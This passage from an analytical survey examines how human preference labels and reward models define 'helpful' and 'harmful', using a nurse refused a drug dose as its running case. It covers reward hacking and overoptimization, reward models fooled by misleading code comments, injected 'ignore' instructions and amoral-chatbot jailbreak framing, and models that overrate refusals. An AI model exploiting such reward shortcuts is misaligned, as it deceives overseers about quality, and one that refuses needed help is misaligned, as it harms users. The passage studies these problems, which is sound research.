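The published instructions differ considerably. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had people rate chatbot conversations for safety. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people from many countries rate chatbots' responses without guidelines on what makes a response good. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset contains scores for helpfulness. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that tells a language model how to judge harm. The table shows how each project would probably judge a refusal to give the nurse her dose.

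| Project | What the judge decides | The refusal to the nurse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's harmlessness task | Which response is more harmful, in the judge's own sense | Depends on the judge |
| DICES | Among other things, whether the conversation could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm | Probably not harmful, because a refusal doesn't directly facilitate anything |
| The language model's prompt | Whether the response is offensive, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives consequential advice without care | Probably not harmful, because a refusal gives no careless advice |
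| HelpSteer2 | How helpful the response is overall, from 1 to 5 | Probably a low score, with no question about harm |
| PRISM | How good the response is, from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | One rating covers help, harm and everything else |

The wording in DICES and in the language model's prompt leaves little room to count a missing dose as harm, while Anthropic's wording let workers decide. The same person could label the same refusal differently for two of these projects without changing her mind. The meaning of "helpful" varies too. Another prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* asks the language model to predict which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote, and mentions that people upvote answers for being entertaining as well as helpful.

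Labellers can follow new instructions without changing what they mean by "helpful" or "harmful". OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data but not in the final evaluations. A labeller could therefore rank shoplifting advice above a refusal in training and below it in evaluation, while judging the advice equally helpful and equally harmful both times. The data contain only the rankings, so we can't tell from them whether a labeller's priorities changed or the meaning of the words did.

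The setting also affected what Anthropic's workers were judging. In the harmlessness task, each conversation continued from the response the worker had marked as more harmful, so it tended to get worse. The workers were therefore comparing responses to people who, unlike the nurse, were trying to cause trouble. Bai and colleagues think this design made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they recommend that others have workers steer conversations in the better direction.

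Some projects also discarded the most contested cases. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, and the original HelpSteer2 release left out examples on which judges strongly disagreed. Both choices make sense for training, but they make the judges' standards look more settled than they were.

### How often judges agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

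$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If judges choose each of two options half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers gives a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found low agreement between judges in two datasets, using a version of kappa that penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs, and kappa was 0.27. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response in about 12,000 pairs, and kappa was 0.39. In 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, judges favoured different responses and at least one judge had more than a slight preference.

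To find out why, the researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned each one or more causes. They attributed 14% of disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 at least partly to errors in a response, 38% and 44% to length, and about a fifth of each to an underspecified request. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes by the judges. Their evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes from the texts, and three of them agreed only moderately about which causes applied (kappa was just under 0.6). Two judges might also agree that a helpful response serves the asker, but disagree about which response does so because they picture different askers.

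DICES is the most detailed record of judgements about safety. In its main part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 people for poor work, which left 104 ratings of each conversation. Just over 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Company safety experts also labelled each conversation, and they disagreed with the majority on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%. Careless clicks by individuals are unlikely to move a majority of 104 people so consistently in one direction, so the experts probably had a stricter threshold, knew more about the risks or used a different standard.

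Group membership explains some of the variation in DICES, but the pattern depends on the measure used. Latine raters agreed with each other most by one measure, and White raters did by two others. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from errors, poor task design and unclear conversations.

PRISM shows that people can agree a quality matters without agreeing about which responses have it. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. But these importance ratings correlated only weakly with how participants later rated the same qualities in actual conversations, and with how much they said each quality had influenced their choices. Kirk and colleagues note that the weak correlations may be due to the particular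 conversations, models or task design.

The rankings of PRISM's 21 models also depended on the topic. Zephyr-7B ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Rankings differed between regions too, and samples of 100 people gave noisy results. Response length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

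High agreement can also be misleading, because it may reflect how the labellers were selected. Reward models trained on the choices of some of OpenAI's labellers predicted the choices of the others almost as well as those of the labellers they were trained on, but all 40 contractors had passed the same screening test. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than human values in general.

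Judges may also agree in ordinary preference data because they never saw the responses that would have divided them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing them responses chosen to express contrasting values. A grieving user, for instance, might prefer comfort that appeals to faith or comfort that doesn't mention it. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when language models generated sets of four responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets on average included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

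### Three explanations of disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the judges. It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. But two judges could differ systematically either because they hold different values or because they mean different things by the same word.

Suppose one crowdworker marks the refusal to the nurse as the more harmful response and another marks the response that gives the dose. They may share a concept of harm but disagree because one of them made a mistake, perhaps about whether the dose is safe. They may share a concept and agree on the facts, but weigh the risk of an overdose against a night of pain differently. Or one may count withheld help as harm and the other not, in which case they mean different things by "harmful".

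An agreement rate can't distinguish these explanations. If a researcher and a crowdworker share a standard, each applies it correctly with probability p and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Anthropic's figure of 63% agreement is consistent with judges who share a standard but each independently misapply it about 24.5% of the time. It is equally consistent with judges who make no errors but whose standards conflict on 37% of the pairs.

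A result from Bai and colleagues suggests that mistakes explain some of the disagreement. Their reward model picked the better response in 86% of the comparisons in Anthropic's benchmark for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. People averaged 75% when another group tested them on it. A model can outperform the people who labeled its training data if they share a standard, because their random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But the people tested weren't the crowdworkers whose labels trained the model, and the benchmark's answers reflect Anthropic's view of which responses are better.

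Other kinds of data would separate the explanations more directly.

| Test | One judge made a mistake | They weigh harms differently | They use the word differently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show the same judge the same pair again | A careless answer often changes | The answer is usually the same | The answer is usually the same |
| Ask for reasons | One judge relies on a false claim or misses something | Both mention overdose and untreated pain | One says that withholding help isn't harming |
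| Let them discuss the facts | They usually converge | They may still disagree about which harm is worse | They agree about what happened but not about the word |
| Also ask which response the assistant should give | They disagree until someone corrects the mistake | They probably disagree | They may agree |

Without the last test, we could mistake a judge who doesn't count withholding help as harm for one who thinks it's unimportant. If a judge says that the refusal isn't harmful but that the assistant should still give the dose, she cares about the patient's pain but doesn't call withholding the dose "harm".

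Researchers have collected only some of these data. The Community Alignment dataset, published by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, with at least ten judges for each of 2,582 prompts. Judges wrote reasons for 44% of the comparisons. One liked a response about child development for its "measured advice". But they were explaining their preferences, not why they would call a response helpful or harmful.

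Repeated judgements by the same person are harder to find. The main part of DICES has 43,050 rows, one for each of its 123 raters on each of its 350 conversations, so nobody rated a conversation twice. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also collect judgements from different people rather than repeated ones from the same person. None of these datasets records what judges thought before and after a discussion. DICES comes closest, because five experts checked each label that a colleague had given, but the published labels don't show how anyone's mind changed. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that group deliberation may produce different results from asking people individually.

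DICES offers a partial test of whether judges use words differently. Its raters answered 16 narrower questions instead of the broad question "Is this unsafe?", and Aroyo and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if a rater said yes to any of them. The raters still disagreed a great deal, so different ideas of what "unsafe" covers can't fully explain the disagreement. But the narrower questions also contain contestable terms, such as "serious" harm and "controversial" topics.

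*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences in preference data reflect diverse human values rather than errors. That goes further than the evidence, since some judges rushed through DICES and Anthropic's workers rewarded dead links. But the paper's recommendation to publish each judge's label would help whether the differences come from values or errors. Nvidia has since done this for HelpSteer2, which originally gave only average scores, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues needed those labels to study the disagreements.

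### Whether preferences record values

Even if all judges agreed, their preferences might be the wrong kind of data about value. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that "preference" is a thin concept, meaning only that one option ranks above another. A preference could be a tendency to choose the option, a liking for it or a considered judgement that it is better. "Helpful" is a thick concept, because calling an option helpful partly explains why it is better. Without such reasons, a model is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways she would endorse.

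They propose describing a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as helpfulness and honesty. She then weighs the standards against each other where she can. Finally she chooses, and her click records only that choice. On this description, OpenAI's change in priorities changed how labellers weighed the standards, while their evaluations may have stayed the same.

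One reply is that helpfulness and honesty can be features that feed into a reward function, so learning values means learning the right features. Tan and colleagues see considerable merit in this view, but answer that judging helpfulness requires working out what the asker is trying to achieve and whether the response furthers it, not just detecting an observable feature. They also object that using a single reward function assumes people can always weigh their values against each other.

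A better reply is that much preference data records more than bare preference. Anthropic asked its workers which response was more *harmful*, so they had to apply a thick concept, and a large network might learn to estimate people's goals rather than just detect simple features. Tan and colleagues concede that language models may approximate the meanings of many evaluative words. The criticism is therefore stronger against Community Alignment, whose judges picked the response they preferred and gave no reason for more than half of their choices. Still, Anthropic's data show which response a worker chose but not why, so a worker who disliked the tone of the response giving the dose leaves the same record as one who feared an overdose.

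*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that RLHF depends on assumptions taken from fields that meant different things by them. These assumptions are that people have preferences, that all of these can be measured, and that a higher reward means better behaviour. Control engineers minimise costs they can measure, such as energy use, while the term "reward" comes from psychologists' experiments on animal learning. Both costs and rewards are supposed to stay the same whenever the situation is the same, but people's preferences change over time.

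Lambert and colleagues also mention economists who doubt that preferences are what people really value. On this view, a preference may be a convenient summary of someone's perceptions, duties and legal constraints. A labeller who marks down the dose because she thinks the company wouldn't allow it fits this description.

In his lecture, Lambert also criticizes the mathematics. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy a few axioms. One is transitivity, which means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold for the preferences used in RLHF.

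The best reply is that developers don't need the axioms, because the Bradley–Terry model can predict how often a group of judges will pick one response over another even if no judge has a utility function. Lambert also gives the practical defence that people can often recognise a better answer even when they couldn't write one. Preference data have improved chatbots in their users' judgment. OpenAI's labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

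This reply supports using preference data to predict choices, but not the claim that the resulting score measures helpfulness. The evidence that InstructGPT succeeded also consists of labellers' choices. If preferences drift, a label from 2022 is less reliable evidence of what the same person would choose today, and even less reliable evidence of what they would choose on a hospital ward.

### From the labels to the network

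Suppose that developers collected repeated judgements, reasons and discussions about hospital cases, and that nurses and crowdworkers both came to count a missing dose as harmful. If the target property is whatever the judges meant, this would be strong evidence about what it includes on the ward. If the judges split into stable camps that used the word differently, there would be no single property that they all meant, and the developers would have to choose a camp or accept a mixture. One such split would show that the judges lack a common standard. Agreement on any number of pairs is weaker evidence that they have one, because they might still disagree on other pairs.

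Better labels would not show what an existing network had learned. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. On average, it scored two responses 1.57 points apart when the judges had agreed on which was better, and 1.22 points apart when they had disagreed. Even reward models trained on every judge's individual labels gave many disputed pairs about as wide a gap in scores as undisputed ones. A wide gap is therefore poor evidence that the judges had agreed.

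The labels also do not determine which feature of the responses produced the gap. PRISM's participants tended to rate longer responses higher, so a network that favoured length could match many of the same labels as one that favoured usefulness.

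## Tests of reward models in new contexts

Researchers test which features a reward model has learned to favour by keeping the trained model fixed and changing the subject of the prompt, the wording of the responses, or the information about the user. They then count how often the model still ranks the better response first. Someone has to decide beforehand which response is better, and people may disagree about that in a new context.

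### Accuracy across subjects

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and hadn't appeared in earlier tests. In most of the benchmark, a model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The table gives results for the model with the highest average, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, and for a larger one, QRM-Gemma-2 with 27 billion. (It leaves out a sixth subject, questions with several right answers.)

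| Subject | What makes a response right | Skywork-Reward-V2 | QRM-Gemma-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focus | It answers the question that the user asked | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| Safety | It refuses or complies as a rubric requires | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Factuality | Two language models both judged it accurate | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Maths | Its answer is correct | 77.6% | 70.0% |
| Precise instructions | It obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% | 37.2% |

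QRM-Gemma-2 is nearly perfect on safety but not far above chance on precise instructions. Its score may not measure exact obedience to instructions, or the model may be unable to detect violations such as a stray "u". The maths results suggest that ability matters a good deal. Reward models that Malik and colleagues built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those they built on Llama models ten times the size, and Qwen models are strong at maths. On other subjects the preference data mattered more. One collection helped with focus and safety, another with factuality.

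The safety figures are weaker evidence about the nurse's case than they appear. Malik and colleagues deliberately kept this part of the benchmark conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. That policy tends to exclude questions like the nurse's, so the 96.7% figure mostly reflects cases that people regard as settled.

High scores can also reflect familiarity with a test. Leading models scored 95% or more on the original *RewardBench* (2024), and models scored about 20 points lower on its successor. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in RLHF. Papers such as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still use the successor.

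### Rewording that should change nothing

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench* by altering pairs of responses from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response ranks higher. They tested seven models that output scores and three language models that name the better of two responses. The table shows some of the larger effects and one small one for comparison.

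| Change | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 91% | 75% |
| Put the right response above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | URM, 8B | 87% | 44% |
| Take the box from around the right maths answer and put it around the wrong one | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 95% | 73% |
| Add the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs | GRM, 3B | 96% | 90% |
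| Add "# bad" to the right program and "# good" to the wrong one | GRM, 3B | 96% | 10% |
| Wrap a harmful request in a story about an amoral chatbot | Self-taught evaluator, 70B | 91% | 8% |

Random guessing would get about half the pairs right. GRM got only 10% right, so it must have been responding to something, probably the comments. Nine of the ten models stayed at 88% or higher when both programs carried "# bad", so the presence of comments alone doesn't explain the errors. With the misleading labels, eight of the ten fell below 50%.

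Whether these rankings are mistakes depends on what counts as a better response. Wu and colleagues label the pairs on the basis that comments don't affect what a program does. But a user might trust working code less if every line had "bad" on it, and in that sense find it less helpful. The amoral-chatbot story raises a similar doubt. The harmful answer follows the story's instructions and the refusal doesn't, so a model that measured how well a response follows the prompt would rank the harmful answer higher, as the 70B evaluator did. But another model's accuracy rose from 91% to 96% with the same story.

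The paraphrasing result is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, and no particular rival property predicts which pairs changed ranking. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues don't guarantee that each one kept the original's exact meaning, so some of the changed rankings may have been right.

Retraining can reduce this sensitivity, though it produces a new network. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On a set of tricky chat questions, the alterations lowered a standard model's result by 16.6 points and the new model's by 8.7, although the new model had been trained only on paraphrases. The new model also scored about four points lower on the unaltered questions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since rerun the tests on reward models built from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

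### How much a shortcut counts

The boxed maths answers show how to estimate a model's reliance on a shortcut. In the original data, every right answer was boxed and no wrong answer was, so a model could do well by looking for the box. After the swap, the wrong answers were boxed instead. Skywork-Reward's accuracy would have dropped to about 5% if it had used only the box, and would not have changed if it had used only the mathematics. The actual result was between the two.

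A rough way to put this in numbers is to suppose that the right answer adds a points to the log-odds of ranking a response first, and that the shortcut adds or subtracts b points:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{agree}}}{1-p_{\text{agree}}} = a+b, \qquad \ln\frac{p_{\text{conflict}}}{1-p_{\text{conflict}}} = a-b$$

Here p is the model's accuracy, measured separately for cases where the shortcut agrees with the right answer and cases where it conflicts. For Skywork-Reward, accuracies of 95% and 73% give a ≈ 2.0 and b ≈ 1.0, so being right counted about twice as much as having a box. For Tanwar and Atanasova's small harmlessness models, accuracies of 99% when refusing was right and 6% when answering was right give a ≈ 0.9 and b ≈ 3.7, so refusing counted about four times as much as being right.

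These sums assume that the two influences simply add up and that the two sets of questions are equally hard, neither of which is likely to be exactly true. Still, they show why "the model learned the intended property" and "the model learned a shortcut" aren't the only options. A score can depend on both, in proportions that vary from model to model. (If so, the property that the score measures may be a mixture that has no ordinary name.)

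Researchers have also tested whether reward models use length and style as shortcuts. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write responses that took the same stance in opposite styles. They then tested two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges. With no information about the user, five of the six favoured verbose responses over concise ones, while Gemini-2.5-Flash favoured concise ones. Several also favoured cold, formal or difficult prose. Such a preference is an error if the score is supposed to measure helpfulness to a user who doesn't like long and formal answers, but not in itself, because some users do.

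### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A refusal is often the harmless response but seldom the helpful one, so one would expect a reward model that judges one quality well to have some trouble with the other. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 reward models on 37 kinds of request for help and 12 kinds of harmful request. It ranked the top ten models separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. For example, Eurus-RM-7B picked the more helpful response in 82% of pairs and the more harmless one in 69%, while Starling-RM-34B scored 77% and 80%.

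Zhou and colleagues take the negative correlation among the top ten models as evidence of a trade-off, but part of it may come from looking only at the top ten. A model that is weak on one quality usually gets into the top ten by being strong on the other, which can produce a negative correlation there even if the two abilities are positively correlated in general. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation calculated from the published scores is about +0.67. GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored 81% on both. The conflict is therefore real for some models, but a single model can do fairly well on both.

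GPT-4 supplied the labels. For each prompt, it listed five features a good response should have, then rated the responses on those features. On a sample of 200 pairs, people agreed with its labels 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness. GPT-4o agreed with the harmlessness labels slightly more often than people did, but this may reflect its similarity to GPT-4 as much as how harmless the responses were.

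Accuracy varied much more between contexts for harmlessness than for helpfulness. Some leading models got more than 70% of pairs right on requests about sex, while others did worse than chance. All of them were weak on privacy and intellectual property. They tended to do well on "specialized advice", but this may not apply to the nurse's case, because the harmlessness prompts came from people trying to provoke bad behaviour.

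RewardBench 2, published in 2025, offers a partial update. Skywork-Reward-V2 leads its table on precise instructions and is within a fraction of a point of the best safety score, so it did well on safety without losing accuracy elsewhere. But the benchmark has no general test of helpfulness, and compliance counts as correct on its safety questions when the rubric calls for it, which removes much of the conflict. In 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the source of the conflict inside small reward models, which the next section covers.

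### When the user's values are stated

Ghate and colleagues also tested whether reward models adjust to individual users. They built 288 user profiles by combining 18 sets of values, drawn from real answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 combinations of style preferences. A model received a question, such as whether family is important, along with two responses and some or all of a profile. It had to pick the response that the user would prefer. The full benchmark has 165,888 pairs of responses.

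The model that did best with the full profile picked the right response 42% of the time without a profile and about 75% of the time with it. The full profile contained about 200 statements of value and four of style. When the profile contained only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99%. This is partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1, which wasn't one of the six models tested, chose correctly from the relevant statements. The gap of about 25 points therefore reflects the difficulty of finding the relevant statements among many others, and perhaps also differences between GPT-4.1 and the tested models.

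A reward model that favours a religious answer for a religious user and a secular one for a secular user may have a context-sensitive concept of a good response, adjusting its standard to the user much as people adjust what counts as "old" to the thing they are describing. Its score would then measure a single property, "suits this user". But a model with no concept of a good response could get the same results by matching words in the user's profile to words in the responses.

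A better test would include stated values that shouldn't affect the ranking. Suppose the nurse's profile describes her as bold and impatient with medical caution. One response gives the right dose in cautious language, and the other boldly recommends ten times as much. If the score measures harm to the patient, the right dose should rank first whatever the profile contains. If the overdose moves to the top, the score depends on the profile. It might still have determinate content, such as "agrees with the stated preferences", but it wouldn't measure harmlessness. EVALUESTEER can't separate these possibilities, because the right answer in every pair is the one that fits the profile.

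Its results on irrelevant statements are some evidence that reward models lack a firm grasp of context. Understanding "old" includes knowing that an animal's species matters and its colour doesn't. Reward models that score well below the ceiling when the profile is full of irrelevant statements often seem to miss which facts matter, though a person given 200 statements might do no better.

The models also favoured style over substance. Ghate and colleagues paired a response that fitted the user's values but not their preferred style with one that fitted the style but matched the values less well. With no instruction about which mattered more, all six models chose the better style more often, by 33 percentage points on average and by 47 for one of the trained reward models. The preference persisted when the user's profile contained four statements about values and four about style. In these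 neutral cases, the benchmark stipulates that the response that better fits the user's values is correct. The profile itself doesn't rank values above style, although most people would probably say that a believer cares more about God than about sentence length.

### Training harder against a fixed score

The tests so far use responses that researchers chose, but in RLHF the reward model scores responses that the chatbot writes during training. After a certain point, the scores often keep rising while the quality of the responses falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

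Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the standard experiment in 2022. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes it, they used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement, and optimised responses against a second, learned "proxy" model. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then declined, while the proxy score went on rising. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score initially grew like √K, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. A simple curve with this shape is

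$$G(K) = a\sqrt{K} - bK$$

where G is the gain in the gold score. With a = 2 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 5 points when K is 25. By the time K reaches 100, it has vanished, and the chatbot is no better than before training.

The gold model is a network that scores any text, so the standard of correctness in this experiment is as definite as the rule about the coin in CoinRun. The result shows that two reward models that roughly agree on ordinary text can diverge on the text that optimisation produces, but it doesn't show that either model measures helpfulness.

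Accuracy on a fixed test set predicts this divergence only loosely. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data in which they had reversed different shares of the labels, then used each in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies for it. A proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the result when they used the proxy to pick the best of several responses, and 0.61 when they trained a chatbot on its scores. Proxies with similar accuracy led to quite different results. Malik and colleagues found that when they built the reward model and the chatbot from different language models, training worked much less well, and even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the chatbot.

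Recent experiments have found the same pattern with written criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on rubric scores for medical answers and tested on a separate, harder set of health questions. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gold score ended 22 points below its peak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less than the one before.

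A decline in the true reward isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy overrates every response by the same amount, the highest-scoring response is still the best one. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour things that the chatbot can easily produce more of. Under some conditions the true reward keeps rising, and under others it falls from the start or falls and then recovers.

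Overoptimization can therefore help to identify what a reward favours, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy rose while true accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model's answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. An observer who knew nothing about the reward could have guessed from these answers that it favoured text that looks like a lawyer's. Such inferences can fail, because training may also push a chatbot into strange text where the score follows no recognisable pattern.

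### Three readings of a failure

Suppose a harmlessness model ranks the refusal first in 90 of 100 hospital pairs in which withholding the answer would hurt the patient. Its accuracy at identifying the less harmful response is 10%. The model may be measuring harm inaccurately in this setting, or accurately measuring whether a response declines the request. There may also be no fact about which property it measures there.

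If the model is measuring harm badly, its errors should depend on how hard the harm is to see. Stating in the prompt that the patient will get the wrong dose without the figure should then reduce them. If it is measuring refusal, the added statement should make no difference, and the refusal should still score higher even when it is plainly disastrous. A polite deflection that contains no alarming words should score higher too. The two explanations can also be tested on pairs in which both responses decline but one adds a dangerous tip. A model that measures harm would give the response with the tip a lower score, whereas a pure refusal detector would have little basis for separating the two.

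Researchers have to choose the rival property before they look at the results, because with enough candidates, some property will fit any set of errors, as "quarmful" fits Anthropic's labels. A fair procedure is to find the rival in half of the errors and check whether it predicts the other half. The "# good" and "# bad" comments pass a test of this kind, since Wu and colleagues designed them to mislead the models, and eight of the ten models then preferred the wrong response more than half the time.

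The tests in this section can give good evidence that a reward model measures some rival property, but only weak evidence that its content is indeterminate, meaning that it measures nothing in particular. Scores that flip under paraphrase and follow no describable pattern don't establish indeterminacy, because an imprecise thermometer also gives scattered readings and still measures temperature. Consistent scores don't rule indeterminacy out either. A model might rank the refusal first in every hospital pair, however the pair was worded, even if nothing settled whether its score was a poor measure of harmful content or an even poorer measure of harmful outcomes.

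Errors that several models share are also useful. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked language models whether the source article supported a summary. The models matched human labels between 70% and 74% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, two models would have agreed in about 60% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed in 89%, so they evidently disagreed with the labels in mostly the same cases. Both may have been responding to some property other than whether the source supported the summary, as Gehrmann suggests. They may also have been right where the labels were wrong, since the human annotators agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

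Every accuracy figure has this ambiguity, because accuracy is agreement with whoever wrote the labels. Anyone can independently check the label on a maths problem, but the labels on the ward questions depend on what the benchmark counts as a fault. A benchmark that counts only harmful content would give a perfect refusal detector 100%, while one that also counts withheld help could give the same network close to zero on the same questions. Gehrmann argues that reward models which apply one organisation's policies aren't really comparable with those of another organisation, and doubts that general benchmarks are much use for them.

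Benchmark designers could avoid some of this by labelling each hospital pair twice, once for each reading of "harmful", and publishing both scores. If a model matched one set of labels 95% of the time and the other 50%, developers would learn something about what the model measures without first agreeing on what harm is.

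## Evidence from inspecting trained reward models

Researchers can examine what a trained reward model scores highest and lowest, or the network's internal activity while it scores, without deciding in advance which response is better.

### Scoring every one-word answer

For each of the ten reward models they studied, Christian and colleagues ranked every token in the vocabulary by its score as an answer to the question about "the greatest thing ever". This covered every possible one-token answer, so they didn't have to guess which responses would be revealing.

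The lists differed sharply even between two small models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The model built on Google's Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder", "hope" and the rare word "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The model built on Meta's Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama-based one.

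To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things taken from Wikipedia and pick the one they rank higher. The ten models scored more than 7,000 of the site's items as answers to a similar question. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, τ was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the website's users. Ignoring ties, this means that two models ranked about 78% of pairs the same way, and a model and the users about 65%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

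The comparison with people is hard to interpret because the users were volunteers who saw pictures as well as names, and the site didn't tell them what to rank things by. They put "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh, while the models ranked both around 320th on average, so the users may have been judging importance. The models' top choices also differed from one another, even though all the models received the same question. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

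This variation shows that developers can't treat similarly trained reward models as interchangeable. It is weaker evidence that the models' scores measure different properties, because two people can mean the same thing by "greatest" and still disagree about whether love is greater than freedom.

### Asking for the worst thing instead

Christian and colleagues also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference. With "worst", words with negative associations scored higher, so the scores depended at least in part on whether the word answered the question, and not only on how pleasant it was.

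But the scores for "worst" were not the scores for "best" in reverse. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "sonder", scored well for both. When the question asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models were more sensitive to differences between positive words than between negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, this pattern reversed on average, but only in five of the ten models individually. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking judges which response is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less able to tell bad responses apart.

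Words for groups of people provide a more direct test of what the score measures. A model that measures harm should give "Jews" a low score as an answer to the question about the worst thing ever, because that answer is hateful, but it has no such reason to score it low as the greatest thing ever. When Christian and colleagues searched for short sequences of tokens with very low scores in the Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared in the results for both questions. "Homosexuals" was near the bottom of the Llama-based model's list for the greatest thing. They think the likely cause is that such words occur disproportionately in responses that judges rejected. If so, the network learned to penalise words that often accompany harm, even where they do no harm. "Pathologist" scored almost as low as "killers" in the Gemma-based model, perhaps for a similar reason.

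All ten models also tended to give common words higher scores as answers to the question about the best thing. After the researchers controlled for how positive the words were, this tendency was significant in only two models, but for the question about the worst thing it remained significant in eight.

One-word answers are unlike most of what reward models score in practice, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to training. Still, the scores depend on how apt an answer is, whether it contains certain words and how common a word is, and that combination doesn't correspond neatly to anything a developer would call "helpfulness".

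### What pretraining leaves behind

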